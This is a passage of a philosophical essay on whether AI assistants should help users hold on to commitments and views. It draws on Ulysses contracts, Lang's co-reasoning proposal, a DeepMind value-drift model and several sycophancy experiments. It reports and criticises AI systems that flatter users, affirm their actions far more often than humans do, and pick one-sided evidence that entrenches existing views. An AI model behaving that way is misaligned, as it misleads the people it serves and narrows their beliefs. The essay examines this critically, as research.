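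This defence works best for people who are already right. Someone who wrongly believed that vaccines cause autism might also see their surroundings as hostile and ask for a filter against doctors. Resolutions have less of this problem because they concern what to do. Chloe can resolve to go to church through a period of doubt, but she can't make it true that God exists by resolving to believe it. Helping her keep going to church leaves her free to think about whether God exists.

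### Getting help from outside

In Holton's later work, a resolution includes an intention and a second intention not to abandon the first when temptation comes. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily as the first. This difficulty gives people a reason to involve someone else. Ana's appetite, for example, can't affect her assistant's memory of what she decided.

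Jon Elster defined self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) as making a decision now that raises the probability of carrying out another decision later. The first decision has to work by setting up some process in the external world. The title refers to Homer's hero, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release.

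The economist Thomas Schelling collected modern examples. At a clinic in Denver, people addicted to cocaine could write a letter confessing their drug use and leave it with the staff, who would send it if a random test found cocaine. A doctor might address his letter to the medical licensing board. He would still be free to use cocaine, but he would risk losing his licence.

Schelling was less sure what helpers should do when a person takes back the request. He described a pregnant woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthesia during the birth even if she begs for it. The obstetrician offers to leave a mask of nitrous oxide within reach, but the woman refuses because she knows she would use it. Schelling did not think the obstetrician could simply assume that her earlier self is the real one. During labour she knows how much the birth hurts, which she could only imagine when she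 made the request.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Some people with bipolar disorder or other recurring illnesses write psychiatric advance directives while well, setting out how they want to be treated in a crisis. Most of these directives state preferences about drugs, hospitals or whom to contact. In a *self-binding directive*, or Ulysses contract, the person asks doctors to treat them even if they refuse at the time. Someone who knows that mania makes them spend their savings and feel healthy may want this very much.

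The laws that allow such arrangements usually include safeguards. In Washington State, people can choose in advance whether they can revoke a directive while they lack the capacity to make decisions, and they can consent to at most 14 days of inpatient treatment. In the Netherlands, the person sets out the circumstances in which compulsory care should begin, but a judge must still authorize it. In Texas, declarations for mental health treatment expire after three years, but if the person is incapacitated on that date, the declaration stays in force until they recover.

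In 2021, Tania Gergel and colleagues reported on an online survey that asked people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom about self-binding directives. Of the 565 who answered the question, 82 percent were in favour, 7 percent were ambivalent and 12 percent were against. Most supporters said that their thinking became distorted when they were ill. Opponents mentioned practical problems and human rights, and some thought that their views during illness were valid too. The respondents chose to take part, and most were judging an idea they hadn't tried. They were also well enough to fill in a survey, so their answers mostly reflect the views of the earlier self.

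The evidence for advance directives in general is better. In a French trial that Aurélie Tinland and colleagues published in 2022, 394 people with serious mental illness either received help from a peer worker in writing a directive or had the usual care. Over the following year, 27 percent of the first group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the second. But the directives were mostly statements of preference, and the trial did not test whether overriding a later refusal helps.

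The psychiatric model would give Ana less protection from temptation than she might expect. It allows doctors to override people who have lost the capacity to decide. Ana is hungry, but she can understand a menu and weigh her options, so under most of these laws she could cancel a directive immediately.

Other schemes bind people who have full capacity. GAMSTOP, a British service that blocks people from licensed gambling websites, lets them choose a minimum period from six months to five years and won't lift the block early. After that, the block stays until they ask for its removal and wait 24 hours. This is easier to accept than compulsory treatment because it restricts one activity for a fixed time and doesn't interfere with the person's body or most of their life.

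### The Russian nobleman

Gamblers who sign up usually still want to stop, at least some of the time. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit describes a young Russian nobleman who wants to guard against losing his ideals altogether. He is a socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears he will grow conservative, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to release him.

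Parfit suggests the wife may feel that only the man she made her promise to could release her from it, and that her middle-aged husband is not that man. Parfit thinks that people can be more or less closely connected to their past selves, and that this makes it natural to speak of earlier and later selves when someone's character changes greatly.

If the husband has simply come to enjoy being rich, Holton's account supports the wife, since this is roughly the temptation the young man wanted to defeat. But the husband may have learned something, such as that a neighbour gave away his land and moneylenders owned all of it within three years. The young man would have wanted to know that, but he instructed his wife to treat every change of mind as corruption, even one based on new information.

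An assistant in the wife's place should therefore not have the final say over whether the document is revoked. It could show the husband what he wrote when he was young, ask what has changed, and make him wait a few months. If he still wanted the land after that, it should let him revoke the document. This would also let a greedy husband revoke it if he was patient and good at making up reasons. The wife might still refuse for the peasants' sake if they had built their lives around the gift, but then she would be protecting them, not just holding her husband to his ideals. She is also answerable for her own promise in a way that an assistant isn't, since a company can change the assistant's behaviour with an update.

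Lang sets a similar limit. He thinks people can't coherently use personalization to put themselves under a dictatorial AI that disregards their own perspective, and compares this to Mill's objection to selling oneself into slavery. He also points out that people are allowed to rewrite their wills, revise their advance directives and divorce. We allow this because we think people's values really do change.

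### Has Ana changed her mind?

Lang's Anchoring Problem concerns an adviser without instructions as clear as the nobleman's. The adviser has one model of the user as they are and another of the person they hope to become, and it gives the advice it expects to bring the two closer together. If the user disowns the second model, the adviser can "drop anchor" by keeping the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" by adopting whatever the user now says. The right choice depends on why the user disowned the model.

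Suppose Ana writes from the restaurant that she isn't a vegetarian any more. The table applies Lang's three explanations to her.

| Explanation | What she might say | Evidence for it | What the adviser should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model of her was wrong | "I never objected to meat as such" | It had inferred her reasons, and she can correct them | Admit the mistake and correct the model |
| Her values have changed | "I no longer believe that" | Her old view feels foreign to her, and she can say what changed | Update the model |
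| Weakness of will, or poor self-knowledge | Either of the above | She feels guilty, or as though she is betraying herself | Keep the model for now and keep talking |

The last row is the difficult one because Ana may sincerely believe what she says. Lang worries about the step from "I find this very hard" to "this asks too much of people". That step is sometimes an excuse, but someone who tries to live by a demanding principle might also discover that they never fully accepted it.

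Lang explains how people can act against values they still hold by using the philosopher Agnes Callard's work on *aspiration*, the process of trying to acquire a value one doesn't yet fully have. Callard distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In the first, a person can value both options without contradiction, as when a visitor with one day in a town may have to choose between a mountain walk and a concert. In the second, an *intrinsic* conflict, the two ways of valuing things oppose each other directly, and a person can't see the situation in both ways at once. The taste of steak isn't a reason to eat it from Ana's usual point of view, but it plainly is from the other. More deliberation may not settle the matter, because what counts as a reason differs between the two points of view.

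In Callard's terms, the point of view that Ana endorses after deliberation is dominant and the other is subordinate. When she gives in to temptation, she acts on a reason from the subordinate view while still believing the dominant one is right. Lang concludes that an adviser should support the dominant view by default but let the user challenge it, since a subordinate view may be the beginning of a new value. His example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape slavery while believing this is wrong and feeling guilty about it. An adviser that took guilt as a sign of weakness would have told Huck to turn Jim in. Lang therefore treats guilt and similar signs as evidence of weakness that other evidence can outweigh.

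Callard also observes that aspiring people act for reasons they can't yet fully grasp. When Ana first gave up meat, she may have had only a vague sense that it mattered. If an adviser had demanded a complete justification then, it would have discouraged the value she now wants it to protect.

### Reasoning together

Lang's remedy is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user each have to give reasons for their claims about the user's values. The adviser brings its records and its ability to find patterns in them, and the user brings knowledge of their own experience. The adviser expects a person to keep valuing what they valued before unless something has changed. A small, well-explained change needs little justification, but an abrupt, important and unexplained one needs more. The adviser may decline to update its model, but it may not forbid or force anything.

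The adviser might ask Ana when she stopped believing that she should avoid meat, what she was feeling when she wrote, and whether she has felt like this before and been glad the next day that she held out. She only has to give the adviser some reason to think that her values have changed, not prove that eating meat is right. Lang admits, though, that people who explain why they dropped a value often end up defending the new one.

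Two versions of Ana's case show what this achieves. In the first, she has said nothing about meat for months. With the waiter standing beside her, she tells the adviser she is no longer a vegetarian and will explain later. The adviser can reasonably say that it will ask again tomorrow, and she can order what she likes. In the second, she spent the summer on a friend's farm, concluded that some animals live good lives, and mentions this on a Wednesday morning. The adviser should ask a question or two and then stop sending the reminders.

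### A higher burden for change

The rule is lopsided, since nobody asks Ana to explain why she is still a vegetarian. Lang says that if the evidence doesn't point either way, the adviser should withhold any update until it learns more. Withholding an update isn't neutral, because the adviser meanwhile keeps advising Ana from its old model, and someone who is bad at explaining herself may wait a long time for it to change.

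How much this matters depends on how often such announcements are real. Suppose 100 people say they are no longer vegetarians. If they say it at dinner, 20 of them have really changed their minds, and if they say it on a quiet morning, 80 have. Suppose also that a strict adviser accepts half of the real changes and 5 percent of the excuses, while a lenient one accepts 95 percent of the real changes and 60 percent of the excuses.

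| When they say it | Adviser | Real changes rejected | Excuses accepted | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At dinner | Strict | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| At dinner | Lenient | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Quiet morning | Strict | 40 | 1 | 41 |
| Quiet morning | Lenient | 4 | 12 | 16 |

The strict adviser does better at dinner and much worse in the morning. So the higher burden makes sense in the situations Ana identified as dangerous and should mostly disappear outside them. Even at dinner, the strict adviser rejects half of the real changes. The total also counts both mistakes equally, whereas Ana's request suggests she would rather get an unnecessary reminder than have her assistant accept an excuse.

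The rule would harm Ben more. Suppose he reads an article about deaths from coal and tells his assistant that he now has doubts about opposing nuclear power. This is an abrupt and important change, and he may not explain it well. If the assistant asks him to justify the change and reminds him how consistently he has held his old view, it repeats in conversation the reward lock-in that Carroll and colleagues warned about in training. Ben never asked for help keeping that view, and without such a request, an assistant has no good reason to demand more justification for changing a belief than for keeping it.

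The other worry is about unequal power. In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Matthieu Queloz replies to Lang that the adviser and the user are not equals in co-reasoning, because the adviser can always point out that the user felt differently on "132 prior occasions", which the user may find hard to resist. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang accepts this description but sees nothing wrong with it, since you should also find it hard to resist if 30 close friends and relatives told you the same thing, or if you read it in your own diary.

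But the 132 occasions on which Ana supported vegetarianism do little to show whether she has really changed her mind this evening or is making an excuse, because her record up to this evening would be the same either way. A record of earlier disavowals would be more useful. If Ana had renounced vegetarianism in restaurants 20 times and retracted that the next morning 19 times, the adviser would have good reason to expect the same again. The adviser should show her that record and let her check it.

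The adviser also needs a theory of what counts as a real change, and Ana doesn't choose it. Lang argues that she can't, because an adviser that let users revise this theory would have to use the theory to judge whether the revision was genuine. He suggests telling users which theory their adviser relies on. That is worth doing, but a user who rejects the theory would still have to persuade an adviser that relies on it. Lang agrees with Queloz that preventing domination matters more than helping people fulfil their aspirations. If so, Ana must be able to end the arrangement without having to persuade the adviser.

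### Expiry dates, reviews and ways out

The existing practices suggest several limits on such an arrangement. Nobody designed them for AI assistants, apart from Lang's rule against vetoes.

| Limit | Where it comes from | What it would mean for Ana | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Texas's three-year limit on psychiatric declarations | Her request lapses unless she renews it | She may renew it out of habit |
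| Scheduled review | Michael Bratman, as Morton and Paul report him | At a calm moment, the assistant asks whether she wants to continue | The wording may influence her answer |
| Right to leave | Psychiatric laws that let capable people revoke a directive; Lang's rule against vetoes | She can cancel without giving reasons | She may cancel because of the steak |
| Delayed exit | GAMSTOP's 24-hour wait; its use here is an inference from Holton's account | Her cancellation takes effect the next morning | Unwanted reminders for one evening |

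Bratman proposes that when the stakes are high and people can easily find a chance to think calmly, they should by default reconsider their plans from time to time. This complements Holton's advice not to reconsider at the moment of temptation. Ana can refuse to reopen the question at dinner and still reopen it every few months. Without those reviews, her refusals could keep her from ever reconsidering it.

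The best replacement for a burden of proof seems to be a delay before a cancellation takes effect, with no reasons required. The assistant has to wait, but it doesn't have to judge whether Ana is sincere, and the rule treats articulate and inarticulate people alike. If she has really changed, she gets a few unwanted reminders and can eat the steak anyway. If she hasn't, she can withdraw the cancellation at breakfast. The delay should be short, and she should agree to it when she first asks for help. For the nobleman, who stands to lose an estate and may have changed over decades, a few months would be more reasonable than a night.

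When Ana's commitment comes up for review, an assistant that has spent a year reminding her of her reasons is not an ideal judge of whether she should continue. It could ask her a neutral question that she wrote at the start, and show her how often she has overridden the reminders. If she has ignored them at nine dinners out of ten, she can say whether the reminders don't work or she no longer wants what they protect.

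## The view that truth or fit with circumstances decides

A fourth position is that helping someone keep a view is harmful if it keeps them wrong, or out of step with a world that has changed, even if they asked for the help and would approve of it on reflection. Ana could review her request every few months and keep her right to cancel it, but neither would show whether she is right about meat.

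### Beliefs about facts

The standard for factual beliefs is accuracy, and Dev's assistant has done nothing wrong by it. An assistant that agreed as readily with someone who thinks vaccines cause autism would harm that person, even if they welcomed the agreement.

Accuracy is less useful for judging an assistant's methods. Suppose Ben is right that the planned reactor will cost more than it is worth. On this view he has no complaint, because the slanted evidence has kept him right. But his assistant chose the evidence to match what he already thought, so it would have kept him wrong just as reliably if he had been mistaken. A defender of accuracy can reply that we should judge the assistant by its effect on all its users. An assistant that reinforces whatever people already believe will do badly, because some of them are mistaken.

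That reply requires someone to know who is mistaken. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose a check that doesn't. People who update rationally can't predict which way their next update will go. If Ben expected to be surer tomorrow that the reactor will run over budget, he should be surer already. Across many questions, then, starting confidence should not predict the direction of change. The researchers fit a straight line,

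Δ*b* = *M* × *b* + constant

where *b* is the starting confidence from 0 to 1, Δ*b* is the change and *M* is the score. If *M* is 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains on average 0.06 more than one that starts at 0.2, so high confidence tends to grow at the expense of low.

They applied this to language models reasoning through questions, not to people. The score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups in which a model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions and 0.103 on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where people post views and invite counterarguments. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average. In forecasting, models with higher scores were less accurate. Models with a score of zero did slightly better than answering "50 percent" every time would, and those with a score of 0.04 did worse.

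The score detects views that harden, but it would miss a view that never moves. Someone whose confidence stays at 0.8 whatever they read has a Δ*b* of zero every time, so they get the same score as a perfect reasoner.

### Values that suit their time

Accuracy can't settle whether Ana should care about animals as much as she does. A possible outside standard is how well a value suits the circumstances. The historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, argues that each source of energy limits which societies can succeed, and that each kind of society rewards particular values. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, explains that farming communities with suitable values were more likely to survive, so nearly all farming societies ended up with much the same ones. In Morris's phrase, "each age gets the thought it needs". Morris expects the current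 change in energy sources to make some of today's most cherished values useless.

If he is right, an assistant that holds people to their old values may leave them with ways of thinking that suited an earlier age. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a mathematical model of how this could happen.

### The person, the assistant and the moving target

The model represents a person's values as a list of numbers, *V*. A second list, *E*, gives the values that would work best in the current environment, and it drifts over time. The assistant keeps a third list, *M*, which is its model of the person. At each step *t*, the lists change as follows:

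*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ + λ(*V*ₜ − *M*ₜ)

*V*ₜ₊₁ = *V*ₜ + α(*M*ₜ − *V*ₜ) + *w*(*E*ₜ − *V*ₜ)

In the first line, the assistant's model, *M*, moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values. This makes *M* a running average of the person's past values, with recent ones counting most. In the second line, the person's values move a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, because they learn from how life goes, and a fraction α of the way towards *M*, because they keep talking to an assistant that treats them as the person it remembers. The full model adds random exploration and a pull towards the person's neighbours in a social network. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but acknowledge that the term is unusual and that α measures influence.

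Suppose *E* moves in one direction at a constant speed *v*. Eventually the person and the assistant move at that speed too, with the person trailing *E* and the assistant trailing the person. To cover *v* at each step, the assistant has to trail the person by *v*/λ. It therefore pulls the person back by α*v*/λ at each step. The pull of the environment has to make up for this and also move the person forward by *v*, so *w* × lag = *v* + α*v*/λ, which gives

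lag = (α + λ) / (λ*w*) × *v*

With the paper's default settings, α and λ are both 0.1, *w* is 0.05 and *v* is 0.002. The assistant trails the person by 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02 and pulls them back by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002 per step. To offset this pull and still move the person forward by 0.002 per step, the environment has to pull them forward by 0.004, which requires the person to lag by 0.004 / 0.05 = 0.08. Without the assistant's pull, the lag would be 0.002 / 0.05 = 0.04, so the assistant puts the person 40 steps behind instead of 20.

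The formula gives these results for other settings:

| Assistant | α | λ | Person's lag | Gap between person and assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observes but has no influence | 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Default | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| More influential | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Slower to update | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| More influential and faster to update | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

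Doubling the lag lowers the person's fit only slightly at these settings, from 0.997 at a distance of 0.04 to 0.987 at 0.08, because fit in the model equals exp(−2 × distance²). The larger lags reduce fit more.

Faster updating helps, as the last row shows, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that it could make the system unstable. An assistant with a high λ would also treat what Ana says over the menu as her new values.

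### The trust trap

The gap between the person and the assistant is *v*/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A person who checks whether the assistant still understands them will find a gap of 0.02 whether the assistant is doubling their lag or having no effect on them. In the model, the chance that people use their assistant is exp(−5 × gap²), which is 99.8 percent in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues call this a *trust trap*. The person keeps relying on the assistant because the two agree closely, while both fall further behind. Ben's assistant, for instance, describes his opinion of nuclear power perfectly.

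Sudden changes make the problem more visible. In one simulation, the researchers moved *E* by 0.8 and counted the steps until people regained 90 percent of their earlier utility. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer where α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In another, they moved *E* by 1.5. A population with α at 0.1 recovered fairly quickly, while one with α at 0.5 stayed far from the new optimum and kept using its assistants heavily.

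We can see why nobody in the second population leaves by solving the two equations for an average person after a jump of 1.5, with the other settings at their defaults.

| α | Steps to close half the distance | Largest gap between person and assistant | Lowest chance of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 0.38 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.26 | 72% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 0.11 | 94% |

When people change quickly, they notice that their assistant's picture of them is outdated, and they use the assistant less. That picture stays nearly right for people under strong influence, because they hardly change.

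Sycophancy can also hide the mismatch. The researchers represent how much it does so with a number *s*, from 0 up to 1, and multiply the exponent by 1 − *s*. If *s* is 0.8, the lowest chance of use in the middle row rises from 72 to 94 percent.

"Trap" is a slightly strong word for this, because the paper proves that the effects of any single shock eventually die away. The comparison of the two populations stopped 120 steps after the shock, when the equations imply that about 37 percent of the original distance remained for those under strong influence. Also, α stays the same in these simulations however much people use their assistants, so someone who had stopped using theirs would still be influenced by it. Misplaced trust affects how many tasks people hand over to an outdated assistant, but it doesn't make their own values lag.

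### Who decides which values are right?

The researchers stipulate the *E* that the model requires. Anyone far from *E* counts as maladapted, even someone with good reasons for refusing to adapt. If Ana lives among people who eat meat at every celebration, the model might give her a higher score for ordering the steak.

Martin Luther King Jr. defended such people in a 1967 speech to American psychologists, reprinted in Behavioral Scientist's *Martin Luther King Jr.’s Call for Social Science*. Psychologists treated being "maladjusted" as something to cure. King replied that there are "some things in our world, to which we should never be adjusted", and named segregation, religious bigotry and militarism. An assistant that helped an opponent of segregation in a segregated town keep their views would have increased that person's distance from *E*.

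Most farming societies thought slavery natural, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ian Morris on what big-picture history teaches us*. If that belief helped those societies function, it fitted its time but was still wrong. Some philosophers go further and treat a value's usefulness for survival as a reason to doubt it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that use the evolutionary origins of values to cast doubt on them. If people would hold a value whether or not it was correct, because it helped their ancestors survive, its popularity is poor evidence that it is correct.

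Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no ethical conclusion. They write that resisting social change can be a moral necessity, and that their model doesn't distinguish helpful drift from harmful drift. If *E* drifted towards contempt for human rights, the formula would give the same lag of 0.08, and we should welcome that lag because a strong pull towards the past would protect people.

Fit is a more convincing test when a value serves some further purpose. Someone who grew up with too little food may still be unable to throw any away, even when her cupboards are full and some of it has gone bad. The habit no longer serves its purpose, and she would probably agree if a friend pointed this out. But this criticism, like the one Frankfurt could make of Ben's assistant, relies on something else the person cares about. It doesn't apply to Ana unless her vegetarianism was a means to something, such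 as better health, that it no longer provides. There may be no outside standard for values that people hold for their own sake. In the 2020 survey of philosophers reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 33 percent leaned towards the view that the meaning of life is subjective and 32 percent towards the view that it is objective.

This also limits the paper's remedy. Tomašev and colleagues suggest lowering α when a person is far from *E*, so that the assistant stops holding them back while they adapt. This works well in their simulation, but the assistant has to be told *E*, and they say a real system would need a substitute signal. Whoever chose that signal would be deciding which way everyone's values should move.

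### What follows from a pull towards the past

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, the total error rises with the amount of influence, α, even when α is small, so the best fixed α is the smallest possible. This follows almost directly from the assumption that the assistant pulls people only towards their own past, because such a pull can only slow them down when the target is moving away from that past.

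The result reverses if the assistant instead pulls the person towards *E* with the same strength, perhaps by telling them what has changed. The lag is then *v* / (*w* + α) = 0.002 / 0.15, or about 0.013, a third of the lag with no assistant. Real assistants sometimes move people away from earlier views. The paper's introduction cites an experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent for at least two months. Influence can also change people for the worse. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes *value collapse*, in which users drift from the many things they used to care about towards thin goals that a system can easily optimize.

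For the lag to double, *E* must also move steadily in one direction. In the simulations, it takes steps of the same length in random directions, and many of them cancel out. Under the same update rules, this drift would typically leave a person 0.0064 from the optimum without the assistant's pull and 0.0085 with it, a third further rather than twice as far.

The base version of the model assumes that people see the world directly. One extension, which fits Ben rather well, assumes that a fraction φ of what they learn is filtered through the assistant's picture of them. If φ is one half and the assistant has no other influence (α = 0), the lag rises from 0.04 to 0.10, and the gap between person and assistant stays at 0.02. For Ben, *E* can stand for the current facts about reactor costs and safety, so the objection about stipulated values mostly disappears. As those facts change, his assistant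 keeps showing him the ones that suited his opinion when he first mentioned it.

### When a whole population narrows

People's values also help shape their circumstances, so another extension of the model has institutions move towards the population's average values. People who change slowly then slow down their society as well. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn (0.05), the assistants, at their default settings, cut the speed of social change from a half to a third of what outside forces alone would produce. The lag is 0.027 with the assistants and 0.020 without them, a much smaller difference than before. People fit their circumstances better because those circumstances change more slowly, which is another reason not to judge an assistant by fit alone.

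A population can also be worse off even when each member's view looks acceptable. Suppose a reactor will cost 10 billion, and two people guess 6 and 16. Their average is 11, which is nearly right. They consult the same assistant, and both now say 13. Each person is now closer to the truth, but their average is further from it. Scott Page's *diversity prediction theorem*, which Tomašev and colleagues cite, is the general rule that a group's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their guesses.

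Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that AI systems could narrow a population's beliefs until false ones become permanent. They attribute this to double counting. Ben tells an AI what he thinks, and developers train it on what users like Ben say. When it repeats a version of his opinion, he takes this as independent support and becomes more confident. The AI then learns from his increased confidence.

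In their mathematical version, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own honest but noisy measurements and from what the AI tells them. Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief, and *b* the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. If *n* × *a* × *b* is greater than 1, everyone will end up confident in a wrong answer, even though new measurements keep arriving. With 100 people, this happens when both *a* and *b* are above 0.1. The researchers add that people may give less weight to sources that speak for larger groups, so the condition doesn't automatically hold for millions of users.

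They also ran simulations in which a language model played 100 people with opinions taken from ChangeMyView. One topic was whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" they believed to be an expert, though it knew only what they had told it. On all four topics, their opinions started out spread across the scale and ended up clustered near one end.

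But simulated people may converge more easily than real ones. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) reports that simulated agents on their own lost an average of 44 percent of the variance in their opinions over ten rounds, compared with 86 percent in fully connected groups. Some of the convergence that Qiu and colleagues saw may therefore come from the language model used to simulate the people. Their simulated people also received no new evidence from outside, which might have corrected them.

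Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. They measured the diversity of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, this diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which fits their hypothesis if new versions learn from recent users. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain what caused the drops.

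Another problem is that the study counts the concepts people mention, not the positions they take. A user who argued for nuclear power and one who argued against it would contribute the same concept. Measured diversity could fall because people were asking about fewer subjects, even if they disagreed about them as much as ever.

Studies of writing give the general idea some support. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which help from language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views they expressed. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) models how shared assistance can make each writer easier to understand while reducing the variety of language across the population. It finds that personalized assistance can sometimes preserve that variety.

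Whether a loss of variety is bad may depend on the subject. If everyone came to agree with Dev about vaccines, the population would be less diverse but more accurate. For values, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, reject the assumption that reasonable people will eventually converge. They compare a good society to a patchwork quilt and worry about AI systems that overlook lasting moral differences. (Osindero is an author of both this paper and the DeepMind model.) But diversity is no better than fit as a test of any one assistant. If every assistant slanted the evidence towards what its user already believed, as Ben's does, the population could stay as varied as before while each person remained stuck in their existing views.

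## Whether an AI's agreement makes views harder to change

Ben might have gone on opposing nuclear power whatever his assistant told him. In that case, the slant in his evidence would still be a fault, but it would not have entrenched his view. Part of the case against his assistant therefore depends on whether an AI's agreement makes a view harder to change or the person would have kept the view anyway. Experiments can address this question.

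Most of the experiments measure how sure people are, or how extreme their views are, right after a conversation. These measures are only a rough guide to how easily people would change their views, since two equally sure people, like Eve and Finn, can respond very differently to the same evidence.

### One-sided facts and validation

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the designs. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short chat with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their perspective, some with a version instructed to question it, and some with the ordinary model. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their attitude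 to gun control and their certainty before and after the chat. The second experiment used GPT-5, and the topics were abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) point out in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that the ordinary models had no effect on attitudes. That is a large qualification, because few people instruct their assistant to agree with them.

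The third experiment separated one-sided facts from validation, which agreement usually combines. Some of the agreeable chatbots supplied facts that supported the participant's side, and others only validated the participant. The one-sided facts mainly caused the rise in extremity and certainty, while validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. So an assistant like Ben's, which never flatters him but selects facts that support his view, may harden that view more than one that tells him how thoughtful he is.

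Chloe also gets one-sided facts, and these results give no reason to think the facts would affect her less because she asked for them. Her consent changes whether the influence is acceptable, but it may not make the influence weaker. For Dev, extra certainty could be an improvement. The experiments used contested political questions, so they can't show whether anyone became more certain than the facts warranted.

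### Being told you were in the right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal advice instead of politics. They first compared 11 models with human advisers. In one case, which The Decoder retells, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The top-voted answer on Reddit explained that when a park has no bins, you take your rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

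The paper reports that models affirmed users' actions "49% more often" than humans did, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* gives this as "49 percent more likely". The figure makes more sense as a difference in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, humans endorsed the person's action 39 percent of the time, and the paper's chart shows that the models' rates were on average 48 points higher, or about 87 percent. A relative increase of 48 percent would have brought them only to 58 percent. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the human rate was zero and the models' rate was 51 percent, so a percentage increase can't be calculated. On a third set, of statements about harmful or dishonest actions, the models' rate was 47 percent. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is 48.7, which may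 be where the 49 comes from.

Three experiments then tested how affirmation affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read one reply. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns. The table shows the differences between participants who received affirmation and those who received disapproval, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair things |
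|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproval, 75 percent apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed source significantly changed these effects.

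The effects are large for such brief exposure, but they were measured against an AI that took the other side. The criticism may have made people feel less in the right, without the agreement making anyone feel more so than before the chat. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants often read "neutral" replies as approval. As their 2025 preprint explains, if a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model goes straight to suggestions, it has in effect accepted X.

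### Why evidence that fits a guess misleads a careful person

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that selected evidence can sway even someone who reasons perfectly, provided that the person believes the evidence is a fair sample.

Suppose Ben is wondering whether 90 percent of reactor projects overrun their budgets or only half do. He starts out thinking the two are equally likely, and in fact half do. Each overrun he reads about is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the figure is 90 percent, so it multiplies his odds in favor of 90 percent by 1.8. Each project that comes in on budget multiplies those odds by 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2.

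A fair sample of ten projects would contain about five overruns and five successes. His odds would become 1.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 0.006, and he would almost rule out the first hypothesis. But if he mentions that he suspects nearly all of them overrun, and his assistant picks nine overruns and one success, the mix he would expect if he were right, his odds become 1.8⁹ × 0.2, or about 40 to 1. He is then 97.5 percent sure of something false, even though all ten projects are real and his arithmetic is correct.

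He has learned nothing from the evidence, because his own guess determined what it would be. Batista and Griffiths prove a general version of this. If people guess each hypothesis in proportion to how plausible they already found it, and each person receives evidence generated from their own guess, then the average belief across all of them does not change. People who guessed "nearly all" and people who guessed "half" each grow surer of their own guess, and the population gets no closer to the truth.

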